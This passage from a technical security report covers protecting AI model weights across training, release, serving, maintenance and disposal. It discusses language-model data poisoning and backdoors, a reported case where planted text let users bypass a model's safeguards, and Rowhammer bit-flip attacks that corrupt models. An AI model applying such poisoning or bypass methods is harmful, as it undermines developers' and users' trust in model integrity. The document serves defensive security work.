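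### Halting, erasing or destroying

| Response | What an attacker could still obtain | Recovery from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the device and keep the keys | The keys and data, if the attacker gets past the remaining protection | Restart when conditions return to normal |
| Erase the keys | A working chip, and any unencrypted data that the device has not cleared | Inspect the device, reload the keys and return to a checkpoint |
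| Destroy the chip | Fragments, and perhaps data in memory that survived | Buy and install a new accelerator |

Halting the device is a suitable response to ambiguous signs of tampering, such as moderate overheating, but a poor response to a broken mesh, because the secrets remain inside while the attacker continues.

Erasing keys is a good defence against weight theft, since an attacker gains little from a chip that can no longer decrypt the weights. The designer must choose which keys to erase. If the device loses only the keys to its current work, staff can inspect it and put it back into service. If it also loses the key that proves its identity, it can no longer pass attestation, so an attacker cannot alter it and quietly return it to the cluster. The second option is safer, but each false alarm does more damage. IBM's card goes further and cannot start at all after a hard event.

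An enclosure should also let staff see when it has responded to tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. A missing signal could reveal an attack even if the attacker disabled the alarm circuit before it triggered.

Destruction makes most sense when the chip must never work again, as in some uses of FlexHEG. An owner trying to escape a rule might not mind an accelerator losing its keys if it still computes. Explosives would be a poor choice for most data centres because they endanger staff and require permits, training and special shipping. Petrie and Aarne describe electrical alternatives. One applies a damaging voltage and could be added to existing accelerators, while another permanently changes large numbers of tiny switches and has to be part of the chip's design.

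For a laboratory protecting its own weights, the best default is to halt on a soft event and erase keys on a hard one. Destroying the chip as well would add little if erasure works, and it could remove evidence of who opened the enclosure and how.

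## Protecting code, data and weights from training to use

An enclosure can keep intruders away from an accelerator, but it does not protect against changes made to a model before it was loaded, so protecting the model requires checking its files each time they change hands. The DoD guide applies SR-9 to models but gives no method for doing so, and these checks are a practical way to do it.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model with one trillion parameters and serves it to customers. The table follows the model from source code to serving.

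| Handover | Check | What it would expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside packages enter the training code | Pinned versions and hashes | A package that someone replaced after the team approved it | Malicious code in the approved version |
| Source code becomes a runnable program | Signed provenance record from the build service | A program built from different code or on an unapproved machine | A malicious change that reviewers accepted |
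| Collected data enters training | Signed dataset manifest | Files altered, added or removed after collection | Poison already in the data |
| One training stage passes weights to the next | Signed chain of checkpoints | A swapped or edited checkpoint | Tampering inside the training process |
| The release team publishes the model | Signed manifest of the whole package | Altered, missing or mixed-up files | A backdoor added before signing |
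| A server loads the model | Signature and hash check | Changes in storage or in transit | Changes in memory afterwards |

A failed check should block the handover automatically. If it only logs a warning, a busy team may not read the warning until the model is in use.

### From source code to a signed build

A training program can depend on hundreds of outside packages. If the installer fetches the newest compatible versions, an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can reach every user at the next installation. Pinning prevents this by having the team list the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages bring in, so that the installer rejects anything else. The hash is important because a compromised server could supply a different file under the same version number.

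A team that pins its packages no longer receives security fixes automatically, so someone has to review and approve updates. The team can reasonably approve urgent fixes quickly and wait a few days before adopting routine releases, which gives other users time to notice a malicious one.

The next step turns source code into a program that the training cluster can run. Google (2023) describes SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how a program was built. The build service produces a provenance record that lists all the inputs. At SLSA's first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. A laboratory worried about insiders needs the third level, because otherwise an employee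 who can edit a build script might also be able to forge the record.

The cluster then has to check the record against a policy. It should accept a program only if the record lists the right repository, an approved version of the code and the expected build service.

Google suggested extending SLSA to models, with the weights as the output and the code and data among the inputs. The comparison with software is useful but imperfect, because an independent team can often rebuild a program and get an identical file, whereas repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights. The reliability of a model's provenance record therefore depends more on the integrity of the system that wrote it.

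### Dataset manifests

A dataset manifest lists the hash of every file, along with where it came from and when. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden changes to AI models, recommends recording source addresses and timestamps for collected data, and the model that generated each synthetic sample. It also recommends logging every filter and transformation, using storage that nobody can overwrite, and requiring more than one person to approve any change.

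Hashes are especially useful for datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new material at the old address. Someone who downloads the dataset later will get the attacker's material, but its hash will not match the original's.

Training complicates the check because the software shuffles the data and mixes samples from different sources. An ordinary hash depends on the order of its input, so it would change with every shuffle. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, avoid this by hashing each sample separately and adding the results:

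total = h(sample 1) + h(sample 2) + … + h(sample n), keeping a fixed number of digits

For example, if three samples have the two-digit hashes 31, 58 and 76, the sum is 165 and the total is its last two digits, 65, whatever order the samples arrive in. The real method uses much longer numbers, so that an attacker cannot find altered samples with the same total. The software keeps a separate total for each data provider and compares it with the one that provider signed.

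Gan and Ghodsi tested the method on an image dataset and a text dataset. On an accelerator with small batches, the checks took 13% of data preparation time for the image dataset and 5% for the text dataset. On the main processor, they took 41% and 76%.

The total is complete only after the last sample has been processed, and by then the model may already have trained on altered data. A laboratory that trains on trillions of words should therefore divide the data into small portions, with a signed total for each. If a portion fails its check, staff can return to the checkpoint before it instead of abandoning the run.

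### A signed chain of checkpoints

Training jobs save checkpoints regularly, and later stages start from them. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at each stage. One way to do so is to sign a record for each checkpoint that also contains the hash of the previous record:

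record n = signature over (hash of record n−1, hash of checkpoint n, hashes of the code, data and settings used since checkpoint n−1)

Someone who replaces checkpoint 40 must also forge record 40. That changes the record's hash, so they must forge every later record too. A person with the signing key could still rewrite the whole chain. To prevent this, a separate service should hold the key, and staff should regularly copy the latest record's hash to a place that the training team cannot edit.

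The chain shows the order of the checkpoints and what the training job reported about them, but it does not prove that the recorded code and data would turn checkpoint 40 into checkpoint 41. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change so often during training that there is no stable hash to compare them with. Repeating that part of the run would be a direct test, but small differences in the order of calculations usually prevent an exact match. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that auditors can reproduce. Until such runs are possible, a laboratory could repeat a few randomly chosen segments and investigate any unusually large difference.

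Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping more detailed records by saving a snapshot at every training step, but expect this to create major storage problems. For the trillion-parameter model, 100,000 steps would produce 200 petabytes of weights alone.

They give direct edits to weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they expect edits to leave obvious traces, such as many zeros or a sudden rise in the model's error rate. That is reasonable for crude sabotage, but a team that relied on error rates could easily miss a change as small as the *BadEngram* attack, though comparing hashes would reveal it.

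### Signing the release

At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 2 TB. The release team might split it into 400 files, or shards, of 5 GB each. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard way to sign such a package. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The process has four steps:

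1. The signing tool hashes every file, including the shards, the configuration, the tokenizer and the index that says which shard contains which layer.
2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest. The 400 shard hashes take up only 12.8 kB.
3. It signs the manifest once.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.

A recipient checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. Because each hash belongs to a named file, the check fails if someone alters, removes or swaps shards, or combines shards from two genuine releases. A server that needs only shards 17 to 24 can check the signature and just those eight hashes. The recipient should also reject any file not in the manifest, since an extra script could be as dangerous as an altered one.

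Developers commonly sign only the weights as a shortcut. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this by changing the templates that wrap a user's request. Developers often edit these templates after signing, so the signature does not protect them. The attack fails if the developer signs the weights, code and metadata together and the server verifies them all before use.

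#### Whose signature it is

Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can produce valid signatures for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with OMS, avoids such keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company account system, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that identity. The signer signs the release with this key, and a public log records the signing.

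The recipient has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model, sign it from their own account and pass the check.

Some model-sharing sites sign models for their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. Nvidia signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Automatic signing makes adoption much easier, but signing at upload does not protect the file before it reaches the site. An attacker who takes over a developer's account could also upload a malicious model and receive a valid signature.

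A laboratory may not want a public log to show when it signs unreleased models. It can instead use OMS with a private Sigstore system or conventional keys. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's signing tool, lists support for hardware devices that hold the private key. Such devices would suit a release key that few people should use.

### Checking two terabytes at load

Hashing the model takes time in proportion to its size:

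1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 TB

2 TB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

With 100 workers each hashing 20 GB in parallel, the time falls to about 10 seconds. Storage then has to deliver 200 GB per second in total, but a large cluster needs fast storage to load the model anyway.

Checkpoints take longer because they also contain the optimiser's data, which training needs to resume. A common arrangement uses about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB in this case. The same 100 workers would take 70 seconds, and they could do the work while training continues.

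A speed of 2 GB per second is realistic only with suitable software and hardware. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6 GB model on a main processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take about 100 minutes on one machine. Hashing on an accelerator was up to 269 times faster, but SHA-256 was at most 30 times faster on their main test machine because modern processors already have special circuits for it. Their largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters. Based on memory speed, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that accelerators could verify terabyte-sized models in seconds under ideal conditions.

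Large files are easier to manage with a Merkle tree. The software divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, a 2 TB model has about 244 million blocks and the tree has 28 levels above them. If fine-tuning changes one block, the software has to recompute only 29 hashes instead of the whole tree. The tree also lets many machines hash their own shards and combine the results.

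A check at load can be ineffective if the file is read again from storage after it is checked, because an attacker has time to replace it in between. Spoczynski and Melara propose verifying the model on the accelerator that will run it, and Gan and Ghodsi similarly hash the copy already in accelerator memory.

A server is also at risk if it runs a model's code before checking it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that one popular loading function, `torch.hub.load()`, downloads a repository and runs the code in it. Malicious code could copy the server's passwords before a later check fails. The server should verify the complete package before running any of it, and preferably use a file format that can store only data.

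### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key or account signed this exact package. The package may still be unsafe, because the signer may have been deceived about how the model was trained, or may be the attacker. It may also be an old release with a known flaw, so the server needs a list of approved versions too. *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats this basic kind of signature as the lowest of three maturity levels.

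Poisoned training data is the hardest case, because the laboratory itself creates the backdoor and then signs the result. Every hash matches. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They use that number to show why filtering is difficult. At 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words) per document, the poison amounts to

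250 × 1,150 = 287,500 tokens

If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 288 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that a much larger model would need no more poison than the models in the experiments, and that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, although a skilled attacker would try to write documents that it misses.

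Before training, staff can use provenance records to exclude or examine material from untrusted sources. If someone discovers a backdoor after training, the records show which models used the suspect data and which checkpoints were saved before that data was used. They will not reveal poisoned data from a source that appears respectable.

The laboratory therefore has to examine the model as well. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box tests, which use only a model's answers, from white-box tests, which use its weights and internal calculations. Black-box tests are unlikely to find a backdoor with an unusual trigger, for the same reason that random tests rarely activate a hardware trojan. White-box tests can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but an attacker may design a backdoor to evade them too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests of both kinds at every checkpoint,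 with signed records of the results.

They also recommend separating release approval from training. More than one person should authorise deployment, and someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. Even then, they advise limiting what the model can do and monitoring it in use, since no current audit can rule out a hidden backdoor.

#### Two incidents

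In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator showed that an outsider could poison a major model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, who cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards.

A signature would not have prevented this, because the text was already in the repositories when DeepSeek collected it. Staff might have caught it by filtering for known attempts to bypass safeguards, or by testing the finished model with suspicious phrases from the training data. A dataset manifest could then have helped them trace the text to its source and find other models trained on it.

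In the other incident, according to reports cited by Gan and Ghodsi, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged the company's internal models. Gan and Ghodsi see this as evidence that companies should verify models and data before each use. That would help if an insider altered a stored file, since the file would no longer match its signed hash. But if the insider changed the training program, the resulting checkpoints would get valid signatures. Preventing that requires having a second person review code changes and allowing only approved builds to run on the cluster.

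### Changes in memory after loading

A model that passes every check when it loads can still be altered afterwards. Eclypsium's researchers showed this by changing weights in a running server through its auxiliary processors. Other researchers have done it by exploiting the memory chips.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker never writes to the affected memory, so normal access controls do not stop the change.

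Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate accelerator card, an Nvidia A6000. They could flip eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested. They then placed weights from five image-recognition models in vulnerable locations. A single flip reduced the best model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The most effective flips usually needed no more than eight attempts.

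The position of the bit explains the damage. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five of those bits setting its scale. Flipping the highest of the five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That one value can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Flipping the bits that hold a number's finer digits had almost no effect.

Language models are also vulnerable, despite having far more parameters. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched several Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models for the most damaging bit to flip. Flipping one bit reduced accuracy on two standard tests to below random guessing. An attacker would still have to place that exact bit in memory that is prone to flipping.

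#### Error correction

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. The A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the hardware can misidentify them as a single error and change a fourth bit as the repair.

Error correction would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, but it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Some cloud providers leave error correction off by default.

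A later attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), showed that error correction is not always enough. It read the critical rows more intensively and produced up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off. With error correction on, the attack caused 94 errors in an A6000 that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to detect. The detected errors occurred about once an hour and crashed the accelerator each time. Programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error, long enough for the researchers to take control of the host computer. That route required a common memory protection on the host to be off, but an attack using the undetected error worked even with the protection on.

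The researchers did not use GPUThor to degrade a model, but someone who controls the host probably has easier ways to alter the weights than flipping individual bits.

The attack worked on four Nvidia workstation cards from 2020 and 2021. It produced no bit flips on the newer cards the researchers tested or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most data-centre accelerators. The attacker also has to run a program on the same card. A laboratory that trains on its own data-centre accelerators therefore faces less risk than a company that rents a share of an older card. That company should turn on error correction, avoid sharing the card with strangers and watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. Monitoring is only a partial safeguard, because the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026, according to a notice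 from OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium.

#### Periodic re-hashing

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking that a model in service still matches its reference hash. In the 2 TB example, pausing for a 10-second check every hour would take up about 0.3% of serving time. If an attacker altered the model at a random moment, the next check would come after half an hour on average. A service that answers 50 requests a second would have given 90,000 answers by then. Checking every six minutes would cut that to 9,000 but take nearly 3% of serving time.

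The check has to read the copy of the weights in accelerator memory, since that copy may have been altered while the file on disk is intact. The loading software may have rounded or rearranged the weights, in which case their hash will differ from the one in the release manifest. Staff can solve this by recording a second set of hashes immediately after a verified load. The checks should run at unpredictable times, so that an attacker cannot restore the original weights just before each one.

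Attackers can also tamper with the code that runs a model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to gain access to all of an A6000 GPU's memory, with error correction off. They then changed a single instruction in a mathematical library that the models relied on, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so re-hashing them would not have detected the attack. The check also needs to cover the program code in accelerator memory.

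Cached data is harder to protect because it changes constantly. Language-model services often save the intermediate results for a prompt that many users share, such as the operator's standing instructions. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated bit flips in these results. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost always still wrote fluently, but some answers changed. In one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of examples. The error affected every request that used the saved prompt and persisted until the software deleted the saved data. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can hit a chosen part of this cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose storing a checksum with each block and testing it before each batch of requests, which limits the damage to one batch and barely slows the service.

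Continuous checks would leave a smaller gap than periodic ones. *SILK* (2026) proposes an accelerator design that authenticates data as it streams in from memory. For a small language model with 500 million parameters, the checks added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights. Operators cannot add this design to existing accelerators, so for now they have to rely on error correction and periodic checks.

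### Obfuscation and self-checking

Obfuscation and self-checking, two techniques listed in SR-9(1), can delay an attack on model software, but neither is a good substitute for signatures and access control.

Obfuscation is most useful when the software runs on a customer's machine. Suppose a company sells a device with an encrypted model inside. An attacker who copies the program has to find the code that decrypts the weights or checks the signature, and obfuscation makes that search longer. But the program must decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker who controls the device can wait until it does and copy the weights from memory, without understanding the program.

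Scrambling the weights, for example by reordering the neurons in one layer and adjusting the next layer to match, does not help either, because the stolen file still works. Obfuscation also makes the software harder for the developer's own reviewers to examine, which could help an insider hide a malicious change.

A program that hashes its own code will catch accidental damage and careless tampering, but a more capable attacker can remove the check or change the expected hash. Developers can add several checks that test one another, which forces the attacker to find and disable them all. That may take days instead of hours, but an attacker who controls the operating system can make every check read a clean copy of the program while running an altered one.

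*LM-Fix* (2025) describes software that tests a language model for bit flips as it runs and restores the model when necessary. The software detected up to 99% of single flips and nearly all cases with more than two, and slowed the model by about 1–7.7%. It is a good defence against random memory errors, but an attacker who knows how the test works might be able to choose a change that it misses. The test would also miss a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer set up the test.

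Self-checks are more reliable if a separate machine, such as the key server used in attestation, holds the expected values and controls the response to a failure. An attacker who alters the server being checked must then also compromise the separate machine or make the altered server report the expected values.

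## Maintenance, alarms and disposal

A repair can invalidate the checks an organisation made on delivery. The technician breaks the seals, removes a part that may hold secrets and installs one that nobody on site has inspected. Plans often cover this stage only briefly. In the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the guidance on SR-9(1) lists no stage after integration, and the first version has no sections on maintenance, storage media or incident response.

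### How many parts come and go

Hardware in large training clusters fails every day. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators. Hardware caused 78% of them. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, would at that rate have

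1,250 servers × 2.3/1,000 × 365 days × 0.78 ≈ 820 hardware interruptions a year

Many of these 820 hardware failures would not need a new part. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 accelerators, in which it was enough for 73%. If those shares hold for hardware failures, between 220 and 630 of the 820 would need a reset, repair or replacement.

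*ReviveMoE* (2026) supports a similar estimate, citing IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If the rate applies to servers, the example cluster would have 300–750 failures a year. A reset clears some of them, so fewer parts are replaced, but an operator of this size should probably plan for a few hundred repairs a year, or about one every working day.

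Repairs are also concentrated in a few machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers in which three accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that Meta identified 40 "lemon" servers that failed repeatedly, so that it could isolate and replace them. Operators usually do this to save time, but it also matters for security because technicians open these servers most often, and an attacker who can cause a fault can influence when a technician visits. It would be sensible to move a server out of sensitive work and inspect it fully after a second or third unexplained repair.

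### Returns, replacements and refurbished parts

Warranty terms can conflict with tamper protection. Under its advance-replacement service, Nvidia sends a new part first and requires the customer to ship the failed one back within 10 days, which may be too little time to investigate suspected tampering. For some systems, Nvidia also sells a media retention service that lets customers keep failed components that may hold sensitive data. A laboratory should buy such a service with the hardware, because it will be hard to negotiate after a failure.

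NIST's July 2025 draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) treats equipment as still under the organisation's control if a maintenance provider works on site under supervision, or if the maintenance contract protects the confidentiality of the data. A part exchanged under warranty is outside that control because it will not come back, so the organisation has to erase it before shipping and should not rely on the vendor to do so on arrival.

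The replacement may not be new. Nvidia's warranty for the DGX Spark, a small desktop system, allows refurbished parts. Terms for data-centre accelerators may differ, so a buyer should check the contract. The buyer should also ask for the history of any refurbished part, because a previous owner or repair firm has had unsupervised access to it and its original factory certificate does not cover that period.

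Operators may be tempted to skip these checks when repairs are urgent. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, reports that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time. Over six months, automation cut the time to validate a returned server from almost 29 hours to under five, so careful checks need not be slow. Operators can also inspect spare parts in advance and keep them in a locked store, so that they don't have to install unchecked parts to keep a training run going. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimate that operators would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures.

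### A repair, step by step

1. Staff move the server's work elsewhere and tell the key server to stop releasing keys to it.
2. They erase the keys and data on the server, confirm that the erasure worked and disconnect the power. If a part is too damaged to confirm this, they treat it as still holding secrets and keep it on site.
3. They photograph the seals and record their numbers, along with the serial number of every part that will leave or enter.
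4. Two people stay with the server while it is open. An outside technician uses the operator's tools and laptop, since a diagnostic device could carry malicious code.
5. Staff check the replacement as they would a new delivery, against a signed record of its identity and parts.
6. They inspect the open server for other changes, close it and fit new seals.
7. They update the firmware, register the new part's identity and delete the old one. The server then has to pass attestation before it receives any keys.

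After an accelerator is replaced, staff should inspect the whole server, because the technician could have altered the board beside it. Staff can easily forget to delete the old accelerator's identity from the key server's list. If it stays there, someone who obtains the discarded accelerator could use its genuine attestation reports in an attack like the one by Chuang and colleagues.

The laboratory could remove a whole server from a Weight Enclave and repair it elsewhere. This keeps technicians away from the other servers, but the machine needs a full inspection before it returns.

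### Updating firmware

A firmware update deliberately changes the code that attestation is meant to keep constant. If staff update the machines first and the list of approved measurements afterwards, the key server will reject every updated machine. The opposite mistake is to leave old measurements on the list indefinitely, which lets an attacker reinstall a flawed version and still receive keys. The following order avoids both problems:

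1. Staff download the update on an isolated machine and check the manufacturer's signature.
2. They install it on a few test servers. SR-5(2) requires an assessment before an update as well as before acceptance, so they repeat the acceptance tests.
3. They obtain the manufacturer's signed reference values, compare them with the test servers' measurements and add them to the key server's list.
4. They update the remaining servers in batches. Each one restarts and passes attestation before it receives keys again.
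5. On a fixed date, they delete the old reference values and raise the minimum version. Any server still running the old firmware loses access to keys.

Step 5 protects against firmware downgrades even if the hardware allows them. If the hardware blocks them, the tests in step 2 matter more, since staff cannot return to the earlier version. Spare parts need the same attention, because an accelerator stored for six months may hold firmware that the key server no longer accepts.

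Staff also need to notice unscheduled changes. Nvidia's management framework for DGX Spark systems records each machine's hardware and firmware when it arrives, then compares its current state with that record. A difference without a matching repair or update ticket should raise an alarm.

### When an alarm sounds

Staff first isolate the machine by disconnecting it from the network, stopping its jobs and blocking its access to keys. If someone has opened an enclosure that still holds secrets, staff erase the keys before preserving evidence.

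Automatic recovery can interfere with this response. In the cluster that Lablup describes, software retried failed jobs after a median of 11 minutes and handled contained memory errors without removing the server from use. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, but a Rowhammer attack could also appear as a series of memory errors. A restart may clear the evidence and put a compromised machine back into use. Tamper alarms should therefore override automatic recovery, and repeated memory errors on one machine should trigger a review.

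Some evidence disappears when the power goes off, so staff should first copy the logs and request a fresh attestation report, if they can do so without exposing secrets. A compromised machine can falsify its logs, which is a reason to send copies to a separate system continuously. Staff should also photograph the machine, keep the broken seals, save the door and camera records, and lock the hardware away with a custody record. Nobody should return the machine to the vendor until the investigation ends.

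#### Fault or attack

Faults are far more common than attacks, but the two can look alike. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent data corruption, in which hardware gives wrong answers without reporting an error, to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. A deliberate edit to the parameters could leave a similar trace.

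The team found which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. It also developed a test that runs identical training steps on many servers, with all randomness removed, and flags any server whose checkpoint differs. The test is a good way to find a machine that calculates incorrectly, but it does not show whether the cause is a worn-out chip or sabotage.

Monitoring data may not show whether an accelerator failed by itself or was attacked. Lablup analysed 751 measurements around 10 accelerator failures and found none that stood out consistently across types of failure. Physical and administrative evidence is often more informative. An overheated accelerator in a sealed server with a broken fan has probably failed by itself. A broken seal, an unknown serial number, an unapproved firmware measurement or an unexplained visit to the server room suggests an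 attack.

The response plan should set a deadline, perhaps 48 hours, for staff to find an innocent cause. If they have not found one by then, they should treat the event as an attack when deciding about keys, identities and checkpoints. If it was not an attack, the organisation usually loses one server and has to repeat some work.

#### Revoking the identity and tracing the damage

As soon as the alarm sounds, staff can suspend the device's identity by removing it from the key server's list, then restore it if the cause proves harmless. If an attacker may have extracted the identity key, the removal should be permanent. The laboratory should also ask the manufacturer to revoke the device's certificate, because other organisations may still trust it. It should replace any other keys the machine held as well. If the attacker has already copied the decrypted weights, new keys will not protect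 them, and the laboratory has to treat that model as stolen.

Staff then need to find which checkpoints the machine could have affected. They start from the last time they had good evidence that it was sound, which may be well before the alarm. Job records show which runs used the machine after that date, and the signed chain of checkpoints shows what those runs produced. Accelerators in a large run combine their results at every step, so one compromised machine can influence the whole model, including the parts stored on other machines.

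Suppose staff last inspected the machine on day 30 of a run on 10,000 accelerators, and the alarm sounds on day 44. Every checkpoint from those 14 days is suspect, and discarding them would waste

14 days × 24 hours × 10,000 accelerators = 3.36 million accelerator-hours

If the likely cause is a fault, repeating a few training segments without the suspect machine might justify keeping the work. But normal variation between runs could hide a small backdoor, so returning to the day 30 checkpoint is safer for a model that needs strong protection. Inspecting machines weekly would halve the maximum loss in this example.

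### Erasing data and keys

NIST published Revision 2 of SP 800-88, its guide to sanitising storage media, in September 2025. According to NIST, the new version concentrates on how to run a sanitisation programme and, for sanitisation techniques, mostly refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard their organisation has approved.

In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three methods of removing data from storage. Clearing overwrites or resets the storage that a user can reach, and protects against simple recovery attempts. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and may leave the device usable. Destruction gives the same protection as purging but makes the device unusable.

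Clearing is a poor choice for drives that have held secret weights. A solid-state drive might have 1,024 GB of physical storage but make only 900 GB visible to the user, so overwriting the visible part could leave old data in the other 124 GB. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times and recommends purging or destruction instead.

Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data behind. It takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. It works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key has been destroyed. The second condition is a problem for an AI laboratory, which needs backup keys for its checkpoints. One solution is to encrypt the files with a backed-up key and let the drive encrypt everything again with a key that never leaves it. Destroying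 the drive's key then makes that copy unreadable, while the laboratory can still open its other copies.

Different parts of a server need different treatment:

| Item | What may remain | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Weights, checkpoints and logs | Cryptographic erase or another approved purge; destruction if the drive has failed |
| Accelerator memory | Weights and intermediate results | Erase the memory key or overwrite the memory, then remove power |
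| Management processor and firmware storage | Passwords, certificates and network settings | The manufacturer's erasure procedure, or destruction if it has no reliable one |
| Hardware security module | Keys to many other files | Any special erasure the owner's policy requires, then a factory reset |
| Cloud storage | Copies on drives the customer cannot reach | Destroy every copy of the encryption keys |

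The order for security modules follows Entrust's *Decommission and Disposal*. For cloud storage, DoD likewise relies on destroying keys. Its guide also covers disposal of a model's training data, test results, software containers and web applications, which a team focused only on weights could overlook.

A server has storage besides its drives, so Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest asking the vendor for a statement of volatility, which identifies the parts that may hold sensitive data. It is best to get this before buying. After sanitising a device, staff should record its serial number, the method and the result. Open Security Architecture, an online copy of NIST's controls, lists such tracking and verification as requirements in the High baseline, along with regular tests of the sanitisation equipment.

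### Destroying or reselling accelerators

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends secure storage, custody tracking and destruction for decommissioned hardware. Destroying an accelerator is much more expensive than destroying a drive because of the accelerator's resale value. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, an unsigned overview, prices used 80 GB A100 accelerators at $12,000–18,000 each and lightly used H100s at 70–85% of the new price. These figures come from a 2025 company blog and are only a rough guide. At those prices, destroying 10,000 A100s would forgo $120–180 million in resale value.

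Most of the secret data is stored outside the accelerators, whose main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Drives keep their data for years. An operator can destroy the drives and sell the accelerators, provided the vendor's statement shows that the accelerators have no lasting storage that could hold customer data, or gives a reliable way to purge it. Before the sale, staff should remove each accelerator from the key server's list, because its built-in identity will still work for the next owner.

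The case for destruction is stronger for accelerators from a Weight Enclave, because a state could buy them and spend years looking for traces that the vendor did not know about. A laboratory can reduce this risk and keep some of their value by moving them to less sensitive work on its own premises and selling them only when the weights they handled are obsolete, though their price will fall in the meantime. Accelerators that failed before staff could confirm the erasure are better destroyed, since they are worth little.

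Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a storage device may leave parts of it readable. As storage becomes denser, even a small fragment can hold a lot of data, so their draft advises against shredding or pulverising except for the least sensitive information. It lists disintegration, melting and incineration as alternatives. A laboratory that hires a disposal firm should specify one of these in the contract, erase the keys before the hardware leaves, and have its own staff watch the destruction and check off the serial numbers.

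## Judging whether the programme works

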